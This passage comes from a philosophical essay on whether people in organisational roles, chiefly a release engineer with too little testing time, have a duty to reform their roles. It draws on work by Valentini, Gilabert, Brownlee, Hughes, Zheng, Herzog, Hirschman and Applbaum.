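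Klosko, in *Political Obligation and the Natural Duties of Justice*, finds Rawls's attempt to base citizens' obligations on this duty sketchy and unsatisfactory. Even if the duty is sound, it is doubtful that it applies to one company's job descriptions. Rawls devised his principles of justice for a society's main institutions and warned that they might not suit private associations. Those institutions help determine people's liberties and incomes across a country, which a company's release deadline does not. *Types of Justice* (2018) offers a method that points towards a Rawlsian account of justice for associations and personal relationships, which suggests that Rawls had not supplied one.

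Valentini's *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances* offers a way round this difficulty. It treats justice as concerning what people can claim as a right, and the distribution of resources across a society is only one part of that. If Jenny runs a company that delivers food to disabled people, and Carl has paid for its meals and depends on them, Jenny owes Carl his food and he may demand it. If she meets him as a hungry stranger abroad, she ought to help, but he can't claim her help as his due. The release engineer's customers are more like Carl in the first case. They have paid for software that they can reasonably expect someone to have tested, so a deadline that prevents the testing plausibly wrongs them. A deadline that merely makes the engineer's work dull or inefficient wrongs no one, so Rawls's duty does not apply.

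Valentini also applies the duty to a single organisation. In her example, a good university defines academic jobs so rigidly that nobody can cover for an absent colleague. Absences are rare, but when they happen the university cancels classes and returns marks late, which mildly violates the students' rights. The university should write more flexible contracts and encourage a more collegial spirit, and all its members owe it to the students to do a fair share of the work of reform. This looks very much like a duty to change roles that falls on the people who hold them.

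The duty is to try to change the arrangement, not to make up for it privately. Valentini says that where a country taxes the well off too little, justice requires them to support reform, not to give money to the poor on their own initiative. Like a taxpayer who gives privately, an engineer who stays until midnight to run a few more tests may be doing something good, but she hasn't changed the arrangement.

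But a fair share may be small. Suppose 70 per cent of the university's staff campaign for the new contracts, the rest do nothing, and a further push from the campaigners would succeed. Valentini denies that the campaigners owe the students that push as a matter of justice. The students should complain to the university and to the slackers, and should be grateful if the campaigners do more. The campaigners would owe more if the staff already understood their jobs to include covering for one another. A professor in such a university who refused to replace a colleague at a meeting about reforming the marking system would fail in a duty to the students. So how much reform someone owes depends partly on what her role already requires, which is a problem if the role itself needs reforming.

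Valentini thinks *beneficence* may require more where justice does not. This is the duty to help others with one's own resources when the burden is modest, and nobody can demand that a particular person perform it. That fits professors who are all in much the same position better than it fits the engineer, who isn't one of several hundred people with an equal part in the matter. She signs every release and knows better than anyone what the tests leave out. Valentini leaves open how to calculate fair shares, but if they depend on knowledge and position, the engineer's is probably larger than a colleague's.

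### "My role did not allow it"

When a product fails, the person who approved it may say that she had only five days. Put as an argument, her excuse is:

1. Nobody has a duty to do what she cannot do.
2. The engineer could not run fifteen days of tests in five.
3. So she had no duty to run them all before she signed.

People usually credit Kant with the principle that "ought" implies "can", but Gardner points out in *Reasons and Abilities* that Kant used it the other way round. People now infer from someone's inability to do a thing that it can't be her duty, whereas Kant inferred from her duty that she must be able to do it. Kant's argument is no better for the engineer, because an employer could tell her that she is answerable for the product's safety and must therefore be able to ensure it by Friday. To judge her excuse, one has to find out exactly what is stopping her.

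In *Justice and Feasibility*, Gilabert (2017) distinguishes two kinds of constraint. The laws of logic and nature are *hard* constraints, and a duty that conflicts with them is void. Strikers, for example, can't have a duty to win every worker in the country a salary above the national average, because that is logically impossible. Economic, political and cultural mechanisms are *soft* constraints, which make an outcome less likely but can be changed over time. So "feasible" has a yes-or-no sense and a graded sense, a distinction Gilabert introduced with Holly Lawford-Smith in a 2012 article. "Ought implies can" uses only the yes-or-no sense, so a soft constraint may weaken the case for attempting something, but it doesn't cancel the duty.

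The engineer's excuse mixes the two kinds of constraint. No one can fit fifteen days of testing into five with the tests as they are, but the five-day limit is a soft constraint. She also treats signing on day five as physically unavoidable, when she could have withheld her signature. If the deadline binds her, she is not permitted to withhold it, but that is a different excuse, which rests on the authority of her role.

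Where the obstacle is soft, Gilabert argues, people can have *dynamic duties*, duties to expand what they are able to do. The engineer can't test fully before Friday, but she can do something this week that would make full testing possible, or more likely, in the spring. The customers' safety is still at stake, and it would make full testing her duty if she had the time, so she has a duty to take that step now. Gilabert separates what someone ought to bring about if it were feasible from what she ought to do under her actual constraints. A dynamic duty connects the two because she can act on it under today's constraints, and she does so for the sake of what she ought to do once they have changed.

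This is a good reply to "my role did not allow it", because that excuse always applies to a particular time. It may be a complete excuse for the engineer's first release. By the twentieth, she has had perhaps two years to mention the missing ten days, and nothing in her role stopped her, so she is still excused for not running the tests but not for staying silent. Gioia is harder to judge. When he first considered the Pinto at Ford, he couldn't act on crash tests he had never heard of, but he might have asked whether there were any.

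People often claim to be unable to do what they are merely unlikely to do. Estlund argues that someone too selfish to carry litter to a bin still ought to do it. Gilabert replies that such a person won't do it, which is different from being unable to, and contrasts him with Pedro, whose phobia prevents him from brushing a spider away from a helpless friend. Even Pedro should call someone else over. An engineer who is terrified of her manager might likewise ask a colleague to raise the matter. Her prediction that others will never agree may well be right, but it doesn't show that she is unable to ask.

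The engineer can't oblige her employer to move the deadline, so her dynamic duty, if she has one, is to try to get it moved. In another of Gilabert's examples, a psychopath will kill a man's son unless the man draws the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack at the first attempt. It would be odd to say that the man is obliged to draw the jack, since he has no control over that, but he is surely obliged to try by picking a card.

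Without limits, dynamic duties extend too far. Given twenty years, the engineer might become chief executive and set any deadline she liked, but nobody thinks she has a duty to do that. The idea is more reasonable if it covers only changes that are likely to succeed and not too burdensome. It also depends on full testing being *her* duty if it were possible. That is fairly clear for the person who signs, but much less clear for the office manager, who could raise the same matter at the same meeting.

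### Offices and the people who design them

Kimberley Brownlee's *Conscience and Conviction* (2012), a book about civil disobedience, starts from the same kind of conflict but assigns the duty to different people. Brownlee distinguishes a formal office from the moral role that gives the office its purpose. Oljar's (2014) review, also titled *Conscience and Conviction*, gives the example of a police officer, whose office is a post with formal rules and whose moral role is that of protector, which any society needs somebody to fill. Brownlee's *gap thesis* holds that even in a reasonably good society, the rules of an office will diverge from the moral responsibilities behind it. This is partly because moral responsibilities largely can't be written down as rules, so better drafting can narrow the gap but never close it.

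Brownlee then argues that where the gap is more than trivial, the person in the office should normally follow the moral responsibility rather than the rule. That is a lot to expect of her, but so is always following the rule, since that expectation would disregard her capacity to form serious moral convictions of her own. Society therefore has a duty to keep the gap as small as it can, to avoid overburdening the people who might hold its offices. Brownlee calls this the *minimum moral burdens principle*. In the release engineer's case, the principle would require whoever set the calendar to consider what it would be like to sign under it.

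The design of a job seems the right place to look first for the cause of a conflict of duties, because the job's designers can often spare every future holder the conflict by changing one line of the job description. But if the duty to remove the cause belongs to the designers, it is unclear what duty remains for the person in the job.

Brownlee thinks the role holder should be ready to break the rule. Harel, in another review titled *Conscience and Conviction*, thinks this is badly wrong for public officials. He says that, on Brownlee's view, a prison warden who thought a sentence for theft too harsh ought, other things being equal, to let the prisoner out early. Harel replies that punishment is the state's condemnation of a crime, and that it can't be the state's if it depends on the warden's beliefs. He concludes that officials must sometimes defer even to unjust decisions. This argument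 doesn't count against a warden who keeps the prisoner in and writes to the ministry about sentencing, because he still carries out the state's sentence. It also has little force in a private company, where nobody approves a software release on behalf of the state. Asking for a better rule is therefore compatible with both Brownlee's and Harel's positions, although neither review treats it as the role holder's main duty.

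On Brownlee's account, a person who judges an act wrong has a conscientious conviction only if she avoids the act herself, condemns it in others, accepts the risks of standing by her judgment, and is willing to explain it to other people. An engineer who privately deplores the deadline but quietly signs fails most of these tests. But Brownlee uses the tests to decide which convictions deserve respect and legal protection. Failing them shows that the engineer's objection is not very serious, but it doesn't show that she had a duty to reform anything.

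The engineer may also have a complaint. In *Objectionable Obligations*, Moreau asks whether someone can be under a moral obligation and still object, morally, to being bound by it, because it arose from an injustice that continues to taint it. One of Moreau's examples is how institutions distribute the burdens of caring for vulnerable people. If such complaints make sense, the engineer can say both that she has to sign and that the company should never have put her in this position. She is entitled to make this complaint, but she may also drop it. Brownlee's burdens principle exists to protect her, so it would be strange if it added to her burdens by obliging her to complain for her own sake. However, she can't drop her customers' complaint for them.

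Equally, the designers' failure doesn't release her from duties she has on other grounds. Mráz (2025), in *Voters' moral burdens, political equality, and resistance to far-right populism*, discusses left-leaning voters who must choose, election after election, between a candidate they believe in and a centrist who can keep an anti-democratic party out. Mráz thinks it is unfair that this burden keeps falling on the same people, and he argues that those who design voting systems should take it into account, for example by considering ranked ballots. But he holds that, with some exceptions, these voters should still choose the lesser evil when democracy depends on it. So the unfairness of a burden doesn't remove the duty to bear it. However, Mráz starts with a strong independent reason for the duty, which is the defence of democracy. We still need a comparable reason for the engineer to take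 on the release calendar.

### From a reason to a duty

If a woman's two closest friends are getting married on the same afternoon, she has good reason to wish that one of them would change the date, and she may say so. But she has no duty to get either wedding moved, however painful the clash. If the engineer has a duty to get her deadline moved, her situation must differ from the wedding guest's in some relevant way.

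The most likely reason a professional should try to remove the cause of a conflict of duties is her own part in what is wrong. *Responsive Government and Duties of Conscience* (Hughes 2014) makes a similar argument about citizens and laws. It considers sets of connected laws that serve an important purpose but are unjust in significant ways, such as a tax system that pays for vital services but distributes them unfairly.

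1. Citizens have a pro tanto duty to support the system's important purpose.
2. They also have a pro tanto duty not to take part willingly in what they sensibly regard as unjust.
3. If they reject the laws, they fail to support the purpose. If they comply willingly and do nothing more, they take part in the injustice.
4. If they comply while genuinely trying to change the laws, they do neither of these things.
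5. So they have a pro tanto duty to try to change the laws.

Hughes thinks that someone who obeys a law only from fear of punishment is still rejecting it. To show why people often can't reject just the unjust part of a system, he imagines inheritance rules that prevent a gay man, John, from inheriting the home he shared with his partner for forty years, which Jane then buys. A neighbour who thinks the rules unjust still has to ask Jane, not John, for permission to cross the garden, because people need to agree about who owns what. The neighbour can respect Jane's ownership while pressing for a different inheritance law.

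This argument leads from the conflict to a particular person's duty, since both of the duties it starts from are hers. It also avoids the problem of adding two "oughts" together, because she can do something that satisfies both. In the engineer's case, the argument would be that orderly releases serve a real purpose, that she takes part in exposing customers to a risk they don't know about, and that signing on time while pressing for a longer deadline takes account of both.

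The doubtful step is the claim that trying to change a practice alters the character of taking part in it. Hughes defends it by appealing to intention. Two people on a walk together may have different aims, and someone who joins a group to reform it intends something different from the other members. That is true, but a customer who loses her savings to an untested fault may not care what the engineer intended. Hughes allows for this by saying that taking part may only become much less seriously wrong. On this weaker claim, the engineer still has a reason to try to change the practice, but can no longer take part with a clear conscience. Hughes also requires a genuine attempt with some realistic hope of success, and regards a letter that its writer expects nobody to take seriously as little more than grumbling.

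Jobs also differ from states because an employee can resign, while most citizens can't simply leave. Hughes can therefore say that, for citizens, trying to change the law is the only way to avoid both wrongs. An employee who resigns stops taking part in the injustice, and whatever duty she had to support the company's releases largely ends with the job. For employees, then, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that they shouldn't both keep signing and say nothing. Marcus's wording also left resignation open as a way out, and resigning leaves the customers no safer.

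While she stays, though, the duty doesn't depend on her being right. Hughes argues that a man who wrongly believes he owes a friend money and deliberately doesn't pay disrespects the friend, even though there is no debt. Similarly, if the developers already run half of the engineer's tests and she has no way of knowing, her silence still shows how little the customers matter to her. If she asked, she would at least find out. If she owes the company and its customers more than this, and ought to stay and improve the job instead of avoiding wrongdoing by leaving, the reason probably has to come from the job itself, as Collins believes it does.

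## Whether doing a job well includes reshaping it

The duty to reshape a job may come from the job itself, if nobody can do a job well without trying to improve it. Zheng (2018), in *What is My Role in Changing the System?*, argues this about every social role, including parent, neighbour and citizen. A schoolteacher who covers the syllabus and marks the homework may be doing all that her contract requires. But if half the class can't follow the textbook and she has never mentioned it to anyone, most parents would say she isn't a very good teacher.

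Zheng calls the argument the Role-Ideal Model and uses it to explain why individuals are responsible for *structural injustice*, which decent people sustain through ordinary choices within the limits that institutions set. For example, parents who want the best school for their children help keep a city's schools segregated, even if none of them is prejudiced. A release deadline is a much smaller matter, and it isn't obvious that the argument applies to it.

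### From good performance to reform

Zheng defines a *social role* as a set of expectations that apply to someone because of her relationships with other people. These expectations are beliefs about what she will do or should do. She and the people she has these relationships with maintain the expectations through sanctions, which can be as mild as an angry email or her own guilt. A teacher has separate relationships with her students, their parents, the head and the teachers' union, and each comes with its own expectations.

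These expectations never determine exactly what she should do. Parents and the head may want different things from her, and even one group's wishes don't cover everything. A role also has to suit different people in different circumstances, so it can't prescribe a single way of doing everything. The teacher has to make many small decisions, guided by some idea of what a good teacher is. Zheng calls this idea her *role-ideal*, her own interpretation of how she could best satisfy these expectations given her beliefs, values, abilities and experience. One teacher may keep a professional distance and take attendance, while another jokes with the class and forgives absences.

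Zheng argues that when people give someone a role, they expect her to perform it well, which requires her to make her small decisions in line with a role-ideal. To form one, she has to think critically about what the role is for, how a change in the role might serve that purpose better, and whom she could work with. A teacher would ask, for instance, which courses her school is missing and which committees she should join. Zheng holds that in asking such questions she is already pushing the boundaries of her role, which means using its powers to achieve something outside it. Zheng concludes that pushing boundaries is part of doing the job well, and that everyone who has a role has some responsibility for changing the institutions around it.

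Zheng's own job provides an example. A professor can ask to see the dean, and the dean will find the request normal. If she and her colleagues use that standing to press for a new policy in an open letter, a dean who already agrees with them can act more easily by pointing to the letter. The professors have changed what others expect of the dean by doing something that professors may obviously do.

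The last step of the argument is too quick. An engineer can think hard about her deadline every evening without changing anything, so her thinking pushes a boundary only if it leads to some action. The definition of a role-ideal also poses a problem. If a role-ideal is an interpretation of how best to *satisfy* the expectations of a role, and the company expects the release engineer to sign on day five, then she best satisfies that expectation by signing on day five. It is hard to see how an ideal of meeting an expectation could require her to get rid of it.

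The best answer is probably that she faces conflicting expectations. Her managers expect a signature on Friday, and her customers expect tested software. She can't fully satisfy both, and if she takes both seriously, she will want one of them to change. Zheng's argument is therefore strongest for roles with conflicting expectations. It applies less well to Nick Naylor, the tobacco lobbyist, since nearly everyone with power over his career wants the same thing from him.

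Being expected to perform well doesn't by itself create a duty to do so, either. Supporters expect a striker to score, but he wrongs nobody by having a poor season. Zheng concedes that poor performance may not matter at all where the role is trivial. So the strength of the duty seems to depend on what is at stake in the role, which in the engineer's case is her customers' safety. Her role explains why she in particular is responsible for protecting them.

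### Causing a structure and being part of it

Zheng offers the model as an alternative to the best-known account of responsibility for structural injustice, the *social connection model* that the political philosopher Iris Marion Young set out in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). On Young's model, everyone whose actions contribute to the processes that produce an injustice shares responsibility for it. Someone who buys a cheap shirt contributes to the conditions in which a factory underpays its workers, although she breaks no rule and means no harm. Her responsibility is *forward-looking*, meaning that it concerns what she should do now and isn't a ground for punishing her. Gentile (2024) also uses this term for Young's model in *Structural injustice in contemporary political theory*.

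Young thinks that people can fulfil this responsibility only through collective action. To decide what to do, they should consider how much power they have over the process, how much they benefit from it, whether they have an interest in changing it, and whether they belong to an organisation that could act. One of her examples is the student campaign against sweatshops in the late 1990s. Marin (2024) recounts in *Structural Responsibility* that the students focused on their universities, which had more influence over the factories than individual shoppers did, and that several universities then backed efforts to monitor labour standards.

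Zheng disagrees with Young about what makes people responsible. If it is their causal contribution, a shopper can reply that the factory would treat its workers the same without her purchase. Zheng says that people are responsible because their performances of roles *constitute* the structure, whether or not any single performance makes a difference. Similarly, a violinist's playing is part of a large orchestra's performance rather than a separate cause of it. The audience might not notice if she stopped, but she can't disown the performance by pointing out that she plays quietly.

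Young and Zheng also differ on what people should do. Young assigns people a general responsibility for justice on top of their jobs, and she chose not to base it on roles because people use their roles as an excuse to leave things as they are. Gioia's votes at Ford suggest she had reason to worry. Zheng places the responsibility inside the roles people already have, so "it's not my job" no longer works as an excuse. The release engineer might join a campaign for safer software on Young's account, while on Zheng's she should start with her own deadline, perhaps by raising it in a meeting she already attends.

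The difference between causing and constituting matters less for this engineer than Zheng suggests, because no version reaches customers without her signature, so she is plainly a cause of each release. Constitution matters more for people whose individual work makes no visible difference, but it also proves less about them than it may seem to. The violinist is part of the performance, which gives her some reason to speak to the conductor if the tempo is wrong. But the conductor chose the tempo, and so has a stronger reason to change it.

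### Accountability without blame

It would be odd to blame nearly everyone for an unjust structure, even if nearly everyone is responsible for it. Zheng avoids this by separating two kinds of responsibility. *Attributability* concerns whether an act was a genuine exercise of someone's agency, which it must be before anyone may blame or punish her for it. *Accountability* concerns who should bear the burden of putting things right, and a person can be accountable without having done anything blameworthy. A father may have to pay for a window his small daughter broke, even if he was watching her as carefully as anyone could.

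Zheng allows only sanctions that give someone this burden. A school may require a teacher to broaden her syllabus, whether or not she was at fault for the old one, and colleagues may remind her what a good teacher does. The release engineer's manager could ask her to write down what the ten missing days of tests would cover, without first deciding whether she should have spoken up earlier.

In *Moral Criticism and Structural Injustice*, Zheng (2021) borrows a distinction from teaching between two kinds of criticism. *Summative* criticism judges a performance against a standard, as a final mark does. *Formative* criticism aims only to improve the performance, like comments on a draft. Blame is summative and needs a clear standard and a responsible agent. Formative criticism requires only that someone has fallen short of an ideal, so people can offer it early. Zheng asks why anyone should wait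 until a person has built up a blameworthy record before saying something. A colleague who notices the engineer silently signing her second release could raise it then, rather than waiting until the twentieth.

An example in the 2021 article is also awkward for the earlier argument. Zheng divides moral ideals into mandatory ones, such as ending injustice, and optional ones that people choose for themselves, such as being a good professor. If being a good professor is optional, it can't by itself create a duty to reform the university. Zheng could reasonably reply that justice is mandatory and that a role only determines how someone pursues it, but then the duty no longer comes entirely from the role itself.

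Inside a company, accountability without blame can also excuse people who deserve blame. No one designed racial segregation in its present form, so looking for a culprit may well be a distraction. But somebody at the software company set the release calendar. If she knew how long the tests took, blaming her may be appropriate, and passing the burden of reform to the engineer without doing so would be convenient for the person who caused the problem.

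### Herzog's transformational agents

The philosopher and economist Lisa Herzog also argues for changing organisations from within, drawing partly on interviews with people about their work. Herzog (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, uses the term *transformational agents* for people who insist on basic moral norms when an organisation's demands threaten to override them. According to the publisher's note for her 2018 book *Reclaiming the System*, included in the Diversity Reading List's entry on the book, such people engage with their roles critically and creatively while remaining committed to those norms. The norms are to respect everyone, to avoid harming others and to avoid contributing to harm that people cause together. A transformational agent prefers speaking up to leaving, according to the review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*.

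Herzog's standard is lower than Zheng's and easier to defend. Zheng's role-ideal is one person's conception of excellent work, which her colleagues may not share, whereas few people would openly reject Herzog's norm against harming others. But the reviewer complains that Herzog's norm about collective harm doesn't specify how much anyone must do, only that people should "do their bit".

Herzog looks for a middle position between identifying completely with an organisation and holding oneself apart from it. Both extremes are ways of coping with what writers on business ethics call *moral disjunction*, a clash between what a role demands and a person's private moral standards. Before 2012, several banks misreported their borrowing costs to manipulate LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, and profit on trades linked to it. One trader told investigators that this was just part of doing his job. Another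 trader might be kind at home, volunteer at weekends, and tell himself that the person at the desk wasn't really him. In *How to face the moral challenges of organizations from the inside* (Oxford University Press), Herzog rejects the idea that separating oneself from one's role in this way is only a matter of taste, because people's skills and knowledge have much of their effect on the world at work.

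Someone who sees her job as just an act has little reason to improve it, and someone who identifies with it completely may not notice its flaws. But the release engineer would still have her problem even if she felt no such clash.

Herzog's book draws on interviews with 32 people in various kinds of large organisations. It deals first with rules. Applying a rule strictly to an unusual case can produce an injustice or defeat the rule's purpose, so Herzog recommends procedures for challenging rules before that happens. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that someone still has to decide who hears these challenges and by what criteria. The engineer's problem is also different, because her deadline causes problems in every ordinary case. An exception for one release would help her customers once, but it would take a series of exceptions to prompt a review of the calendar.

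Herzog sees divided knowledge as a more serious obstacle. She describes an employee she calls Henry, whose boss asked him whether a new production process was technically feasible. Time was short, so Henry worked through the night and reported in the morning that it wasn't. His boss wanted the process to go ahead and suspected Henry of exaggerating the problems to avoid a new project. Henry felt so insulted that he still remembered the conversation years later, and his boss risked deciding without knowledge he needed.

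This is one man's memory of a quarrel, and such interviews can show how knowledge gets lost but not how often. The mechanism is plausible, though, and it affects what one can expect of people like Henry. He did his job well by any standard, but his boss's distrust made the work useless. Herzog concludes that the duty to prevent dangerous gaps in knowledge falls mostly on those in power, who have to make sure that everyone can speak and that someone listens. An engineer who reports the missing ten days may therefore have done her part even if nothing changes.

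Formal rules won't create this kind of trust. Herzog's interviewees described how people can buy off controllers, manipulate IT systems and falsify accounts. She thinks employees share what they know when their employer treats them fairly and shares information in return. On culture, she advises holding strictly to moral rules, so that standards don't slip unnoticed, and working around an unwise rule instead of openly breaking it. The reviewer finds the advice about workarounds unclear. It also fits badly with the idea of transformation, because a quiet workaround leaves the rule in place for the next person.

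*How Institutions Decay*, a later paper by Herzog, Hindriks and Wittek, argues that psychological and cultural changes can weaken an institution while its formal structure stays the same, and that norms and ideals therefore motivate people only to a limited extent. This is a problem for Zheng too, because a new engineer may arrive with a good role-ideal and lose it within two years among colleagues who stopped worrying long ago.

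### Bad roles and disputed ideals

Some roles are unjust in themselves, and an argument that people should perform their roles well seems to imply that a slave-owner should be good at owning slaves. Zheng replies that roles come and go, and that being good in a role may sometimes mean working to abolish it. People can also use a traditional role for new purposes. During the civil war in El Salvador, women organised protests as wives, mothers and daughters against the military dictatorship's economic policies, and the state found it hard to repress them because it relied on those roles itself.

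The Salvadoran example is a good one, but mothers already had a recognised concern for their families, which they could extend to the country's economy. The role of slave-owner included no comparable expectation to build on. A slave-owner who freed everyone and campaigned for abolition would be doing right, but it seems strained to call him a good slave-owner. The reasons to change roles like this have to come from ordinary morality. This doesn't weaken the argument about roles that have a decent purpose, such as the release engineer's.

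A similar doubt arises about whistleblowers. If an officer of the US National Security Agency reveals wrongdoing there, one might say that she acts simply as a person with a conscience rather than as an officer. Zheng accepts that she exercises her own moral agency, but finds it illuminating to see her as doing so through her role, using its resources and appealing to principles that the agency has sworn to protect.

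Both descriptions seem partly right. A cleaner at the agency who found the same documents on a desk would have the same general reason to prevent serious harm, but she might not understand them, and nobody would expect her to check them. The officer's role gives her that understanding and makes checking part of her work. But it doesn't necessarily permit her to disclose what she finds, because a role can also restrict how its holder pursues its purpose.

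People also disagree about what a good role holder does. In Zheng's example, a Republican and a Democrat will describe a good citizen's vote differently. Zheng answers that a theory of responsibility isn't meant to settle such questions, and that under the model people are obliged to argue about them, which can lead to change. This answer is fair for citizens, because elections settle matters for a time. It is riskier in a workplace. A release engineer whose ideal is speed could push the boundaries of her role by dropping the slowest tests, and sincerely think she was doing the job better. Zheng admits that people can modify roles for the worse.

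Open argument helps only if the right people take part. Some LIBOR traders saw their market as a closed system in which professionals took money from one another, and a trader who discussed his ideals only with colleagues would have heard little to challenge this view. The engineer who wants to cut the slow tests should have to explain the change to someone who represents the customers.

Many people never fully chose their roles, or don't care about the purposes those roles serve. Zheng points out that everyone cares about some role, if only as a friend or a daughter, and that others will expect good work even from someone who hates her job flipping burgers. Zheng adds that a good minimum-wage worker might organise a union or demand conditions that would let her do the work better. That is close to a duty to change role conditions, which seems a lot to require of someone who took the only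 job in town. Her customers can fairly expect safe food, but it is less clear that she owes anyone a better-run restaurant.

Zheng denies that this responsibility is too demanding, because people meet it through work they already do. A parent choosing a school just adds one more consideration, and might look at neighbourhoods she would otherwise have ignored. But Zheng's example is the journalist Nikole Hannah-Jones, who persuaded her husband to send their daughter to a low-income public school in Brooklyn. That was a large decision about a child's education, and it shows how quickly an extra consideration can become a real sacrifice. Zheng later acknowledges that nobody can fully achieve a moral ideal. A perfect professor would tutor every student individually and accept every invitation to serve on a committee. It is reasonable to expect only that people regularly take *some* of their opportunities.

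### From unjust structures to unsafe products

A model designed for racism and poverty only partly fits a company's safety failures. The argument about good performance carries over easily, since it depends on roles and their purposes, and the purpose of a release engineer's job is clearer than that of a citizen's role. Zheng's other argument for involving everyone is that no single agent, however powerful, can transform an unjust social structure, so pressure has to come from people in every role. That argument carries over less well, because one manager at the software company could change five days to fifteen in an afternoon.

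This is why Cribb's emphasis on the people who construct roles matters more in a company than in society at large. His examples come from education and health care, where policymakers and managers shape what a teacher or a nurse can be before anyone takes the job. In *Structures Supporting Virtuous Moral Agency*, Vriens, de Wit and Gross (2024) discuss the related claim that how an organisation divides and coordinates tasks affects its employees' capacity to act morally. They note that there is little empirical evidence for this claim, and study a large Dutch insurance company to help provide some. Herzog likewise thinks that employees need enough time for moral reflection. An engineer who has to fit fifteen days of tests into five is unlikely to have that time, so the schedule she ought to challenge also makes it harder for her to challenge it.

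The manager may not be entirely free either. If competitors release new versions every week, a company that waits an extra ten days may lose customers, and Herzog accepts that organisations can do only so much under such pressure. To that extent the deadline is a structural problem, which regulators or an industry-wide agreement may have to address. But managers often cite competition without checking whether customers would leave over ten days, and an engineer could reasonably ask them to find out.

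In the main recent criticism of Zheng's model, Marin argues that it can't explain structural change. One complaint is that the change it describes stays local. Parents and spouses may come to share housework more equally while the family keeps its place in the wider economy. Marin would have people refuse to conform, like the 1970s feminists who demanded wages for housework and so challenged the idea that it was merely an expression of love. This is a serious objection for anyone trying to end an unjust economic system, but not for the release engineer, who would be very happy with a local change.

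Marin also complains that pushing the boundaries of a role only *adds* expectations and never removes the old ones, because the person has to keep acting in ways that others find appropriate for the role. This seems too strong as a general claim, since engineers often ask for longer deadlines, and if the manager agrees, the old deadline disappears. But the danger is real, because it is much easier for a company to add a task than to give up a deadline. An engineer who raises the missing tests may have to write a report on them as well, and still sign on Friday.

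## Ways of changing a role and who may authorise them

An engineer who asks for more testing time and is only given a report to write has changed her role, but not in the way she wanted. She could instead have used the discretion she already had, refused to sign, resigned, or told somebody outside the company. These options change different things, and some do much more than others to help the next engineer in her role.

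### Five routes

The engineer needs nobody's permission to use her discretion differently. She can run the most important tests first and attach to each release a list of the tests she skipped. This doesn't change the deadline, but it may change the role. Managers who have received such a list for two years will probably expect one from her successor, although a new manager could end the practice with one email.

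Discretion has limits even where no rule states them. Wendel (2019) argues that where the law leaves public officials free, their choices should still be informed by the ideal of legality, which is meant to prevent abuses of power and requires mutual respect between citizens and those who govern them. A similar limit applies in a company. The engineer may reject a version if she finds a fault, but she would be using that power for the wrong purpose if she rejected versions over trivial faults to gain time.

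She can also contest the role by openly asking those with authority over it to change its conditions. If they agree, every later engineer gets the longer deadline. She needs no permission to ask, but only they can make the change, and it may be hard to find out who they are. Her manager may set the calendar, while the sales department has promised customers the dates and somebody else decides the bonuses. Even a good request achieves nothing if it goes to the wrong person, or if the company listens to every objection and then ignores it.

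If she openly refuses to sign until day fifteen, she has to answer for the refusal because nobody has authorised it. It helps only one version's customers unless it makes somebody reconsider the rule, and even then the outcome may not be the one she wanted. After Linda Keen's refusal at Chalk River, her successors inherited a directive to consider patients' health, which she had not asked for. A software company might respond by taking release approval away from its engineers. How much she refuses also matters. If she declines to sign but leaves her manager free to sign instead, she withdraws only her own part. If she uses her position to stop anyone from releasing the product, she makes the company's decision for it.

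An engineer needs to do little more than give notice to resign, but resigning helps the next engineer only if it worries the company enough that it reconsiders the role.

Disclosure to outsiders changes who knows about the problem. A regulator might then require longer tests across the industry, which would help many engineers besides her successor. But the company might restrict what its engineers can see. It is unlikely to permit the disclosure, so she would have to justify it by the law or by the claims of the people at risk. The usual conditions for whistleblowing are demanding. Reporting to a safety regulator resembles contesting the role at a higher level, because the regulator may have authority over the product. A journalist has no such authority and can only put pressure on the people who do.

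### Exit, voice and loyalty

Whether anyone listens to the engineer depends partly on whether she could leave. The economist Albert Hirschman explained why in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how people respond when an organisation they deal with gets worse. They can leave (*exit*) or complain in the hope of improving it (*voice*). *Loyalty* is an attachment that makes them slower to leave.

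Hirschman wondered why the Nigerian railways performed so poorly despite competition from trucks. According to The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*, he concluded that businesses with cargo to ship, who were likely to complain loudest, had quickly switched to trucks. The government owned and subsidised the railways, so the managers didn't much mind the lost revenue. The customers' exit ended the complaints without hurting anyone who could have fixed the service. Hirschman thought the same might happen to public schools if the parents who cared most about education moved their children to private ones.

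But exit can also strengthen voice. Lederman (2016) quotes Hirschman's conclusion that the possibility of exit makes people less willing to use voice but better able to use it effectively. Suppose the company would need six months to replace the engineer, and she could find another job in a week. Her manager has good reason to listen, because her departure could delay releases for half a year. If she had nowhere else to go, he could ignore her with little risk. However, someone who can leave as easily as she can may not bother to complain.

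The threat of leaving helps only while the person making it is still there. Suppose five engineers share the work and two of them worry about the missing tests. Those two will probably leave first, because they mind most. The other three are fairly content, so the manager hears fewer complaints after the resignations and may think the problem has gone away. The next engineer who worries about the tests will have no allies.

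Loyalty can keep the two worried engineers in their jobs long enough to speak up. It can also make a threat to leave more effective, since everyone knows they would prefer to stay. But if they would never leave, the manager has no reason to fear the threat. They will probably do best to complain together and early, while both could still find other work.

Researchers have done fairly little to test how exit affects voice in public services, and a worker's position differs from a customer's. A business that switches from trains to trucks has little reason to keep complaining about the trains, but an engineer who has left can still write to a regulator, unless she has signed an agreement not to. She is entitled to resign, so it is fair to warn the company that she might, but a threat is a poor substitute for an argument. If her manager gives in only because she is expensive to replace, he has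 learned nothing about the tests and may restore the old deadline once he finds a cheaper engineer.

### The authority objection

The people who decide what a role requires are usually accountable to someone. Legislators answer to voters, managers answer to owners, and courts can overrule both. The *authority objection* is that someone who rewrites her own role takes a power that none of them gave her. This objection is most serious for public officials, because their decisions bind people who can't choose to deal with someone else.

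Applbaum's 1992 article "Democratic Legitimacy and Official Discretion" concerns officials who disagree with the policies they have to carry out and have some freedom to act on their disagreement. On the strictest view, an official can argue against a policy until her superiors decide, and must then carry it out or resign. The argument for this view is that voters can hold a minister responsible only if the ministry does what the minister decides. On the most permissive view, an official should use whatever discretion she has to serve the public good as she sees it, because instructions never cover everything, the people who give them can be mistaken, and she remains responsible for what she does.

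Neither view is acceptable without limits. Sanson, the executioner of Paris, could have used the first to defend himself. Under the second, someone who needs a building permit may be affected less by an election than by which official happens to handle the application. On a more plausible view between the two, an official's freedom depends on why her superiors have authority over the question and whether they can still decide it after she has acted.

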